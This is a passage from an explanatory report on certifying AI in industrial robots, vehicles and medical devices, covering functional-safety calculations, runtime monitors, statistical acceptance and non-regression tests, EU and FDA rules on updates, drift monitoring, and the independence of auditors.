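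Next, they calculate whether the design meets that level. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the inputs: the degree of redundancy, the mean time until a part fails dangerously, the share of such failures that the system detects (its diagnostic coverage), and how well it prevents a single cause from disabling several parts at once. If the relay that cuts the robot's power fails dangerously once in 50 years on average, that is 2.3 failures per million hours, too many for level d. If a self-test catches 90% of these failures and stops the robot in time, about 0.23 per million hours remain, which meets level d. The standard's own method adds safety margins. Finally, the engineers deliberately cause faults, for instance by cutting a wire, and check that the robot stops.

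### Why a neural network doesn't fit

The hourly failure rate in ISO 13849-1 covers hardware faults, such as a relay wearing out or breaking. It does not cover the mistakes a neural network makes when its hardware is working perfectly. The network can fail to detect a crouching worker, for example, and it will make the same mistake whenever it gets the same image.

Ordinary software doesn't wear out either, so assessors judge it by the quality of its design and checks, whereas they assess hardware numerically (O’Brien, 2025, in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, a talk for the certification company exida). They trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, look for code that no requirement calls for, and make sure that tests have run every line. None of this works directly on a neural network, whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training. No identifiable group of those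 numbers corresponds to a requirement such as "stop for people who are kneeling". Assessors can still test the network as a whole, from the outside.

The usual protections against hardware faults don't help much against a neural network's mistakes. If one copy of a network misses a worker, a second copy with the same view will miss the worker too. A self-test can find a broken camera, but it can't detect that the output "nobody there" is wrong.

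If a worker approaches six times an hour and the network misses one approach in 10,000, it will miss 600 approaches per million hours, which is 600 times the limit for level d. Confirming by outside testing alone that the network meets that limit would take about three million hours without a miss. safe.trAIn (2025), a German research project on driverless trains, found no generally accepted method in the standards for showing that AI meets a safety integrity level, a scale similar to the performance levels.

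### A simple monitor around the AI

The usual solution is to keep the AI out of the safety function. The AI steers the robot, while a separate, simpler device limits what the robot can do. In the press cell, a laser scanner can detect anything that enters and trigger a stop. The assessor then has to check the scanner, wiring and brakes, but not the AI, as long as it can't override them.

Engineers use ISO 13855 to calculate how far from the danger zone the scanner must detect a person. They assume the person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the scanner takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the robot 0.4 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres. The engineers add at least 0.85 metres because the person may reach past the edge of the scanned area, so the scanner must detect the person at least 1.65 metres from the danger zone. *3D detection zone* (2026), from Germany's statutory accident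 insurers (DGUV), applies the standard to sensors that monitor a three-dimensional space around a robot. The researchers had people do assembly work in virtual reality, and also examined how workers might bypass the zone.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for cars, in which a monitor keeps the AI's output within a set range and the car enters a safe state if the output leaves that range. In its example, the driving function needs the highest automotive safety level, D, but the monitor only has to meet level B. The lower level is questionable, because engineers can split a requirement between two parts only if they can show that each part meets its share. If nobody can verify the AI, the monitor has to meet level D alone.

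A monitor also can't correct for a problem it can't detect. One that only checks whether the robot's speed is within limits won't detect that the camera has missed a person. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that separate research communities have developed monitors for different problems, so each method covers only part of the risk.

The arrangement works best when stopping is safe. A robot arm can stop where it is, but a two-legged robot may fall on someone if it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* mentions a learning-based proposal to replace the plain stop with a fallback that brings the robot to a state of minimum risk. That could put learned software back into the safety function.

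Simple monitors also stop machines unnecessarily, since a light barrier reacts to a trolley as it does to a person. Some developers therefore want to use AI in the safety function. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype camera system that distinguishes people from other objects. Its developers expect it to make production more efficient, but they would still have to prove that it is reliable enough for a safety function.

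The main guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls (as in the press cell), and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It describes risks and methods but, as O'Brien points out, contains no requirements, so an assessor can't certify anything against it. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to provide them, and ISO/IEC lists its first part under the title "Requirements". Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

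### What the certificates cover

Mantis Robotics sells a robot arm, the MR-1, that can move at up to 10 metres per second and work near people without a fence. Werner reports in *Safety Certification for Fenceless, High-Speed Industrial Robot* that the Finnish testing company SGS Fimko certified it to ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, and to ISO 13849-1. According to Mantis, the arm has 47 safety functions, including slowing down when something comes near, and all are certified to level d.

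The certificate covers the arm and the reliability of its safety functions, but not how well the company's "Physical AI" works. A factory that fits a blade to the arm has to assess the finished cell separately, since the blade creates a new danger. Mantis describes the detection as "range-based", which suggests that it measures distances rather than recognising people in images. The certificate therefore isn't good evidence that a neural network has reached level d.

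Sonair sells its ultrasonic sensor, ADAR One, as a separate product that monitors the space around a robot independently of the robot's cameras and AI. According to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*, its certificate, announced on 30 June 2026, clears it for functions up to level d. Sonair told Machine Design that the integrator and the local authority still have to approve each installation.

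The label "Halos Certified" is weaker evidence. NVIDIA, which sells chips and software for robots, awards it after its own inspection laboratory reviews a partner's design and documents. ANAB (2026), an American accreditation body, accredited the laboratory in June. However, NVIDIA benefits when products built on its technology succeed, and the laboratory's checks include whether partners have followed NVIDIA's own safety manuals. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* acknowledges that an outside agency's certification of the final product is a separate assessment.

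### A public test for cameras that recognise people

AI already helps to protect people in systems that only warn a driver. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) sets out a test for cameras that are mounted on construction and farm machines and distinguish people from objects. A test person stands or kneels in at least 20 places around the machine, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet, and then stands in at least ten places with about a third of the body hidden. The system must give a warning every time, and it must never mistake a cylinder about a metre tall for a person, even when the cylinder has a vest on it.

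The test requires a perfect score, but it includes only about 86 unobstructed trials. That many successes without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to 3.4%, and the true limit is higher because the trials can all use the same person in the same yard. The machine stands still during the test, and there is no heavy rain, dust or fog. The test is reasonable for a device that supports an attentive driver, but a robot that relied on the camera alone would need far more evidence.

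### Testing a system that judges parts

A gauge that measures the diameter of a shaft has a known measurement uncertainty, and engineers have standard methods for deciding whether it is precise enough. These methods don't apply to a camera that only sorts parts into good and bad. A guideline from the German engineers' association (VDI, 2017) therefore proposes separate acceptance tests for such systems.

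A tester can use a collection of sample parts or take parts from current production. A collection can include plenty of defects, but whoever assembled it may have chosen the obvious ones. Current production has a realistic mix, but if 1% of parts are defective, the tester needs about 6,000 parts to get 60 defective ones, and someone has to recheck the parts the camera accepted to find any defects it missed.

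An invented factory makes 10,000 metal brackets a day, of which 1% have a crack. Before accepting a new camera system, it runs 60 cracked and 300 sound brackets past the camera five times each, and repositions them every time:

| | Cracked brackets | Sound brackets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected all five times | 51 | 3 |
| Rejected some of the time | 6 (in 18 of 30 passes) | 9 (in 15 of 45 passes) |
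| Never rejected | 3 | 288 |
| Share of all passes that ended in rejection | 91% | 2% |

At these rates, nine of the day's 100 cracked brackets would escape to customers, and the system would wrongly reject 198 sound ones.

Inspecting every bracket twice and rejecting any that fails once would reduce the escapes only from nine to about 6.6 a day, and would raise the false rejects to about 264. If the mistakes were random, only 0.8% of cracked brackets would get through both passes. But the camera never detected three of the cracks, perhaps because they lie in shadow. Further passes won't reveal those, so moving a lamp might reduce the escapes more than a second inspection would.

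Whether the second pass is worthwhile depends on what the mistakes cost. The second pass saves over €1,000 a day if an escaped crack costs €500 and a false reject costs €2, but it loses money if an escaped crack costs only €5.

Repeated passes show how consistent the system is, but the sample is still 60 cracked brackets, not 300. Three undetectable cracks out of 60 are consistent with a true share anywhere from 2% to 14%.

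The score also needs a margin above the requirement. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a system has to be more than 90% accurate. Getting 94 of 100 parts right isn't enough to show this, because a system that was exactly 90% accurate would do at least that well 12% of the time. Getting 188 of 200 right is enough, though the percentage is the same, because a 90% accurate system would get at least 188 right only 3% of the time, which is below the usual limit of 5%.

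### AI-MATTERS

AI-MATTERS, the EU-funded test network for manufacturing, offers companies pilot lines, robot cells and partly working factories where they can test AI for inspection, maintenance or planning and find out whether it works with existing machines.

Irida Labs, a company that makes vision software, used the network to test a program that inspects welds. The company reports that the program identified defects with over 97% accuracy and took less than two seconds to predict a weld's diameter and whether molten metal had been expelled from the joint. But if only 3% of the welds were bad, a program that passed every weld would also be 97% accurate, so a buyer needs separate figures for how often the program passes bad welds and how often it rejects good ones.

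The software company CASP tested AI that plans the work of several robots. According to the European Commission's *From Testing to Deployment*, the time needed to reconfigure the robots fell from one or two months to 5.5 hours for minor adjustments, and the system achieved "100% collision avoidance". The published account doesn't give the number of runs, and ten runs without a collision, for example, would still be consistent with a collision rate of one in four. The result also concerns coordination between robots, so it isn't evidence that they would avoid people.

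### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. (Some older texts give 14 January, which the EU later corrected.) Makers of most machines will still assess their own products. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts. A notified body must always be involved in assessing products in Part A. Makers of products in Part B can do their own assessment only if they follow harmonised standards that cover the relevant requirements.

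According to a European Parliament summary, Part A has six categories. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Another covers machines with such a system built in, though the notified body then examines only that system.

The Regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". The term most naturally describes a system that keeps learning in use, but Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that a network that stopped learning before sale also counts, because it evolved during training. The consultancy has an interest in a broad reading, but one of the grounds for putting a product in Part A supports it. That ground is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and that uncertainty also applies to networks that have stopped learning.

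The choice of reading matters most for a company that builds its own person detector, with a fixed network, into a robot. The company needs a notified body only under the broad reading, because ordinary industrial robots are in neither part of the annex. A detector sold separately is at least in Part B, which includes devices for detecting people, so its maker needs a notified body until a suitable harmonised standard exists.

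In 2026, the European Parliament and Council moved machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable rules, citing the specific nature of machinery and saying that applying both the Act and the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps". EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, in principle, manufacturers won't need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

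The Commission must now add the AI Act's main requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including risk management, training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act, but only one, on quality management, exists so far.

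The European Trade Union Confederation objects that this leaves a gap in workers' protection. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI should brake for people but fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows what went wrong. They argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't replace one, and that nobody knows how fully the Commission will transfer the AI Act's safeguards.

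They are right about the uncertainty, but they overstate the gap before 2028. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk products wouldn't have applied until 2 August 2028, so workers lose no protection from the move if the Commission adopts equivalent rules by its deadline. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements also apply from January 2027. If the Commission is late, though, there will be a gap.

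The definition of "self-evolving" could leave a more lasting gap. The UK government's memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) explains that products outside Annex I don't count as high-risk, and estimates that relatively few machines are currently high-risk. An ordinary forklift isn't in the annex. If its maker builds in a braking system with a fixed network and the narrow reading of "self-evolving" prevails, the maker won't need a notified body, and the requirements transferred from the AI Act won't apply to the brake even after 2028.

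## Reassessing a system after it changes

A notified body that certifies a forklift's automatic brake examines one version of it. If the maker sends out new software a month later, nobody outside the company has tested the updated brake. A test result can also go out of date without a software change, for example when a warehouse installs dimmer lights or drivers get used to the brake and stop looking behind them.

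Under American device law, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Repeating the whole assessment after every update would cover new versions, but a company that updates monthly would never finish. Regulators therefore have to decide which changes need a new assessment and which the maker can check alone.

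### Comparing the new version with the old

A non-regression test checks whether a new version still does correctly what the old version did correctly. Suppose a company runs two versions of a program that detects people on the same 1,000 images:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 902 | 18 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 50 |

Accuracy rises from 92.0% to 93.2%. On 952 images the two versions did equally well or equally badly, so these images can't show which version is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, uses only the other 48. If the versions were equally good, each of the 48 would be as likely to be a fix as a new error. With b fixes and c new errors, the test statistic is:

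χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 18)² / 48 = 3.0

Two equally good versions would differ at least this much about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08), so the improvement isn't significant at the usual 5% limit. With 2,000 images and the same proportions, the statistic would be 6.0 and the improvement would be significant (p ≈ 0.01), but the company would also have 36 new errors instead of 18. McNemar's test compares only the number of fixes with the number of new errors, not how serious they are.

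If an update fixes 30 errors and introduces 18 new ones, the new errors may matter more than the net gain of 12. The 30 fixes could be cardboard boxes that the old version mistook for people, while the 18 new errors could be people in wheelchairs whom the new version fails to recognise. People who work with a system also learn where it fails. A radiologist who knows that a program misses nodules behind the heart will look there herself, but she has little reason to recheck the places where it has always been reliable, which is where new errors appear. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found in experiments that an update can make an AI system more accurate but make the person and the system perform worse as a team.

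An assessor should therefore examine each new error and set a separate limit for serious ones. By the 3/n rule, a version that makes no new errors on 1,000 images could still make them on up to 0.3% of images, or 300 in every 100,000.

Arbaretier and colleagues, reporting on the French PRISSMA project, describe a stricter goal for automated transport services. A correction should remove the fault without changing how the vehicle drives over the thousands of kilometres where it drove well. Engineers can find and rewrite a faulty line in conventional software, but with a neural network they have to work out which layer and weights to adjust, and few tools help with this. They then have to confirm the correction in the real world, because simulators aren't yet faithful enough. The project estimates that each update takes six months to a year of iterations.

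They would also ask why the earlier tests missed the fault. The scenario library may not have included the situation, or the simulation may have been too easy. Adding the case to the library at least protects later versions against the same failure.

In 2024 they wrote that methods for proving non-regression were improving but that nobody could yet apply them directly in practice. Since then, the medical literature has progressed mainly in comparing versions, and makers can now agree on these comparisons with the American regulator before they develop an update. The comparisons still don't prove non-regression, because they limit how much worse a new version can be on average, and a few serious new errors can fit within that limit.

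### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

In the US, a maker normally needs a new FDA authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law allows an exception for changes that the maker has described in a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It divides the plan into three parts, shown here for the imaginary lung cancer program from the section on device review:

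| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it should reach | Retrain the program for two more brands of X-ray machine |
| Modification protocol | The data, tests and pass thresholds, fixed in advance | Test on 300 cancers from hospitals that supplied no training data, and rule out a loss of 5 points in sensitivity |
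| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks, and how the tests control the risks | More hospitals can use the program, but it may get worse on older machines |

The maker submits the plan together with the device, and the FDA authorises both at once. From then on, the maker runs the plan's tests itself and can release any version that passes without first showing the FDA the results. The plan can also cover software that updates itself.

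If the new version misses a threshold, the maker can't release it under the plan. Releasing it would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell. A significant change that isn't in the plan, such as adding tuberculosis detection, would probably need a new submission. The FDA recommends telling users that the device has a plan, what has changed and how the current version performs.

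The law guards against the gradual decline that critics of the 510(k) route fear. If another company uses the lung cancer program as its predicate, it must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes made under the plan.

Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan, though published counts disagree on how many. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, examined 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of them (5.4%), as Eglovitch reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) for 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*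 found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. The 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 add up to 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found for all three years, so the researchers must have counted differently.

Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and say the barriers are unknown. One barrier is probably that a maker has to know, before selling the first version, what it will want to change later.

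Hospitals can't learn much about the plans either. In the first of these studies, 72% of the public summaries covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would be told. No summary in the radiology review described continuous monitoring or stated how far performance could drift before the maker had to retrain the system.

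### An update made under a plan

IMVARIA, an American company, has published the results of one such update. Its program Fibresolve helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, on CT scans. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, some of whom work for the company, ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

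| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found among 83 patients with the disease | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Correctly ruled out among 217 without it | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The two versions disagreed on ten patients. Since version 2 was right about six more patients than version 1, it must have fixed eight errors and made two new ones. For numbers this small, testers use an exact form of McNemar's test, which gives a p of about 0.11. The paper reports 1.00, apparently because its test compared the number of positive results from each version, which was 63 for both. That comparison would give the same result even if one version had flagged only the wrong patients.

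The plan required the company only to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points in sensitivity and in specificity, not to show an improvement. The data easily ruled out both losses. For sensitivity, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. But the margin is generous for a program that finds only 41% of cases. A 10-point loss would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients, nearly a quarter of those version 1 had found.

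The lung measurement was missing for 29 of the 300 patients. Version 2 falls back on version 1 for such patients, so testing on them couldn't reveal any new errors. If the company keeps using the same 300 patients to test versions 3 and 4, the results of each test could also influence the next version.

### Planned changes in Europe

The AI Act's article on conformity assessment, which AESIA reproduces, requires a high-risk system to undergo a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the maker didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

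This resembles the American plan but is much vaguer. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) note in *AEGIS* that it remains unclear what makes a modification substantial, and that no EU law sets up an equivalent of the FDA's procedure. Where a notified body reviews the documentation, it can at least object to a vague description. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, the maker assesses its own system, so it would write the plan, test the update and decide whether the change was substantial.

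Medical devices must also follow the MDR's rules on changes. For class III devices, the notified body must approve changes that could affect safety or performance. For most AI software, which is in class IIa or IIb, the maker must report plans for substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. Whether a retrained model is such a change is partly a matter of judgement. Regulators' approaches to changes may become more alike. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for authorities that want to introduce change plans.

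### Auditing how a maker handles updates

For cars, the EU and Japan apply UN Regulation No. 156, which dates from 2020. Before an authority approves a vehicle type that can receive software updates, it or its technical service audits the maker's system for managing them. The auditors check whether the maker knows which software each car has, examines which other systems an update could affect, and protects updates from tampering. If an update fails halfway, the car must return to its old software or enter a safe state. The certificate for the management system lasts up to three years.

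The maker has to record whether each update affects anything the vehicle's approval covers. If it does, the maker must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. The approved software has an identification number that an inspector can read from the vehicle.

The weak point is that the maker is the first to judge whether a change affects the approval. Suppose it changes how the car filters raindrops out of its lidar data and records that this doesn't affect the approval. The authority then won't hear about the update, let alone test it, even if the new filter also removes some distant cyclists. An auditor can look at a sample of such decisions and ask who made them and on what evidence, but the Regulation doesn't prescribe a non-regression test for the driving software. An update can also fail to fix the fault it was meant for, as Waymo's first fix for the school buses in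 Austin did.

In the American armed forces, software needs an authorisation to operate, which officials traditionally renew about every three years. Since 2022, the Defense Department has also offered continuous authorisation. To get it, a team has to show that it constantly monitors its security controls, can respond to attacks and knows where its code comes from. It can then release new versions without waiting for approval of each one.

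This authorisation covers cybersecurity, not accuracy. New software for the target-recognition drone could pass every security scan and still find fewer tanks in snow than the previous version, so the programme needs a separate non-regression test on images the contractor has never seen. The tests can run automatically on each new version, but a trial with soldiers can't, and Defense Secretary Hegseth's aim of using new AI models within 30 days of their release leaves little time for one.

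Certified companies get regular visits instead, such as the yearly audits that agrifoodTEF lists for LNE's scheme. A company that releases a new version every month makes 12 updates between visits. If it released one of them without testing, an auditor who examines three at random has a 25% chance of finding it. An experienced auditor would do better by starting with the updates that followed a complaint or were rushed. For medical devices, the notified body also makes at least one unannounced audit every five years in addition to its yearly audits, which makes it harder for the company to tidy its records first.

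### When the surroundings change

A system can get worse without being updated. Testers call this drift. The direct way to detect it is to keep comparing the system's answers with the correct ones, but the correct answers may arrive late. The hospital in the earlier example, with 20 chest X-rays a day, would see only about 36 lung cancers in half a year. If a program's sensitivity fell from 78% to 60%, the hospital would have only about a 60% chance of noticing from those cases, even once all the diagnoses had arrived. Sometimes the correct answer never arrives, as when a robot fails to detect a worker who walks past unharmed and nobody records the mistake.

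Monitors therefore also track data that is available immediately. They can compare new inputs, such as patients' ages or image brightness, with earlier ones. They can also count how often the system raises an alarm or users overrule it.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alarms from Epic's sepsis model in 24 hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. There were 43% more alarms in the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case than in the three weeks before, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alarm rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alarms off in April 2020.

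Counting alarms doesn't require diagnoses, so a hospital could have seen the increase within days. But the increase alone doesn't show that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the additional alarms may have been right. An unusual count is a reason to check a sample of cases by hand.

Afdideh and colleagues tested a more systematic monitor of inputs, using public research data from two hospitals. A statistical test compares the values of each of 34 patient measurements in a new batch of patients with earlier values. The drift score appears to be the share of measurements that differ significantly, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 0.30. With batches of 500 patients or more, it raised an alarm for every batch from the second hospital and for none from the first. With batches of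 only 25 patients, the score was much worse at distinguishing the hospitals (an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, compared with 1.00 for batches of 100 or more).

The slow ageing of a scanner would probably be harder to detect than a switch to another hospital's patients, which is a large and sudden change. The monitor also can't detect when the same measurements come to mean something else, for instance because a new virus causes a fever that resembles sepsis. It doesn't check the model itself either. In one run, the researchers deliberately mixed data from the second hospital into the training set while new patients still came from the first. The retrained model's sensitivity was 70.2%, down from 72.3% for the original, but the drift score stayed at zero. A separate comparison with the original model's results showed the decline.

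Factories can recheck their systems more easily. The maker of the metal brackets could send the same 60 cracked brackets past its camera every morning. A lower score would reveal a dirty lens or a failing lamp before production began, but the test would not show whether the camera could detect a new kind of crack. A food processor can do the same with marked pieces of shell.

Regulators seldom learn of gradual drift in an AI device's performance. The FDA's adverse event database collects individual incidents, and Afdideh and colleagues point out that a slow loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has asked the FDA whether the agency needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after sale.

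### When a supplier changes the model

A company that builds a medical app on another company's language model may not control when the model changes. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) warns that if the supplier retrains the model, its clinical behaviour can change without any action by the hospital. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured such a change in OpenAI's GPT-4. The March 2023 version correctly judged whether a number was prime in 84% of cases, and the June version in 51%, although both had the same product name. Those versions are obsolete, but a supplier can still change a model while keeping its name.

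Under the AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system by giving it a medical purpose takes on the maker's duties. The model's supplier must give the company the information it needs to fulfil them. Khan and Saeed point out that the company may be unable to force a supplier outside the EU to do so, and recommend making the documentation a condition of the purchase contract. The contract should also require the supplier to give notice before any change to the model.

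The company can often choose a dated version that the supplier promises not to alter. This works until the supplier retires that version, often with only a few months' notice. If a reassessment took as long as PRISSMA estimates for vehicles, the old version could become unavailable before the company had finished testing its replacement. If a model's weights can be downloaded, the company can run the same copy for as long as it likes, but it then has to find and fix security faults itself.

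The United States has not yet settled its rules for such products. By June 2026 the FDA had apparently not authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a discussion paper published in August, FDA (2026) asked, among other things, how to monitor these devices after sale. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Whatever the rules, the company can keep a fixed set of questions with known answers and run it before every switch to a new model, and regularly in between in case the supplier changes the model without notice. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the company should first run the set twice on the old version to measure this variation. Suppose 15 of 1,000 answers that were right the first time are wrong the second time. If 18 answers go from right to wrong after an update,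 that is hardly more than the old model's variation. To separate new faults from chance, the company has to put those 18 questions to both versions many times, starting with the ones where a wrong answer could hurt a patient.

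## Who pays the assessor, and what the assessor may see

When an outsider assesses a product or an update, the maker usually chooses the assessor and pays the fee. EU product law lets a maker apply to any notified body designated for its kind of product. A body that refuses more certificates than its rivals may lose customers, and the patients or workers harmed by a bad certificate are not among those customers. This pressure can affect the result even without a bribe, because an auditor can plan fewer days on site, accept the maker's own test images, or pass a borderline score.

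### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting plants had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

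The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

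Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new rules cut such false reports by 80%, to about 6%. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones cut their pollution the most. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

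The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. But the re-checks must have been hard to ignore, because an auditor who invented ten readings had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of a college repeating at least one of them.

A second laboratory could easily re-check an X-ray program by running the same version on the same images, but a weeding robot would be hard to re-check because the first test removes the weeds. Two honest assessors may disagree about what counts as unreasonable risk in a car's safety case, so a different verdict on re-checking wouldn't prove that the original assessor had been lenient. Paying assessors centrally also helps only if makers have to take part. The hospital researchers who compared X-ray and eye-screening products didn't depend on the vendors' fees, but many vendors didn't take part.

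### How far a notified body has to look

A maker can also deceive its assessor. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, and the German company TÜV Rheinland was its notified body. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a different gel from the one in its approved file. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never inspected the business records or ordered an inspection of the implants, according to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The EU's highest court held that the law then in force didn't generally require a notified body to make unannounced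 visits, examine devices or read business records. But the body had to stay alert and, if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. Notified bodies exist to protect patients, but national law determines when patients can claim damages from them, according to the court's press release (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017)).

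French judges then had to decide what should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. PIP bought far less of the approved gel in 2002 and none in 2004, although it made about 20,000 of these implants that year. The auditors had checked the purchasing department. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

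TÜV Rheinland had argued that comparing purchases with production required complex accounting, because PIP bought many materials for many products and an auditor would have had to allow for old stock. TÜV Rheinland also said that the reported rupture rate had been no higher than other makers' until late 2009. The accounting argument is reasonable for a small discrepancy, but an auditor needs no calculation to notice a year without any purchases of the main ingredient, and could have asked to see the old stock.

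The court still quashed part of the appeal ruling. The appeal judges had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud started in 2002 and the judges themselves found that the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. In February 2023, an appeal court ordered the company to pay 13 victims between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* notes that French courts have definitively rejected some other claims as inadmissible. In 2024 the Cour de cassation again held that the certifier could be liable, because unannounced inspections or ones prompted by the facts could have revealed the defect, as Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product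 Liability and Safety 2025*.

Under the MDR, notified bodies must now make unannounced audits and must normally test a sample of devices during them. For software, a notified body could compare the copy running in a hospital with the one it certified. An AI maker's records can also contain contradictions, as PIP's did. If the technical file describes training images from eight hospitals but the company has contracts with only three, the assessor should ask where the other images came from.

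### Safeguards and their limits

Accreditation is the usual safeguard against a careless or biased assessor. The accreditation body reviews an assessor's procedures and a sample of its files, and watches some of its staff at work. This can reveal incompetence, but it doesn't change who pays the assessor. Gujarat's auditors had official certificates and TÜV Rheinland had an official designation.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) makes it harder for a maker to shop for a lenient assessor. A maker can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and if it withdraws an application before the decision, that body must tell the other notified bodies. A maker can still ask around before applying.

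The AI Act bars notified bodies from helping to design the systems they assess and from consultancy that conflicts with their independence. In practice, it is hard to separate findings from advice. An auditor can report that the test set contains no night images, but one who also says which images to buy and how to retrain the model is giving advice, and may be reluctant to fail the retrained model a year later. LNE sells both advice and certificates, so it has to keep the two activities separate.

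A maker that pays for testing before certification can also submit only the best of several results, as with the repeated missile tests described earlier. The notified body should therefore ask for every test report, including those from other laboratories.

Inspection bodies can be accredited even if they aren't third parties. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for them, distinguishes three types:

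| Type | Position | Comparable case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Independent of everyone with an interest in the item | An outside inspection company |
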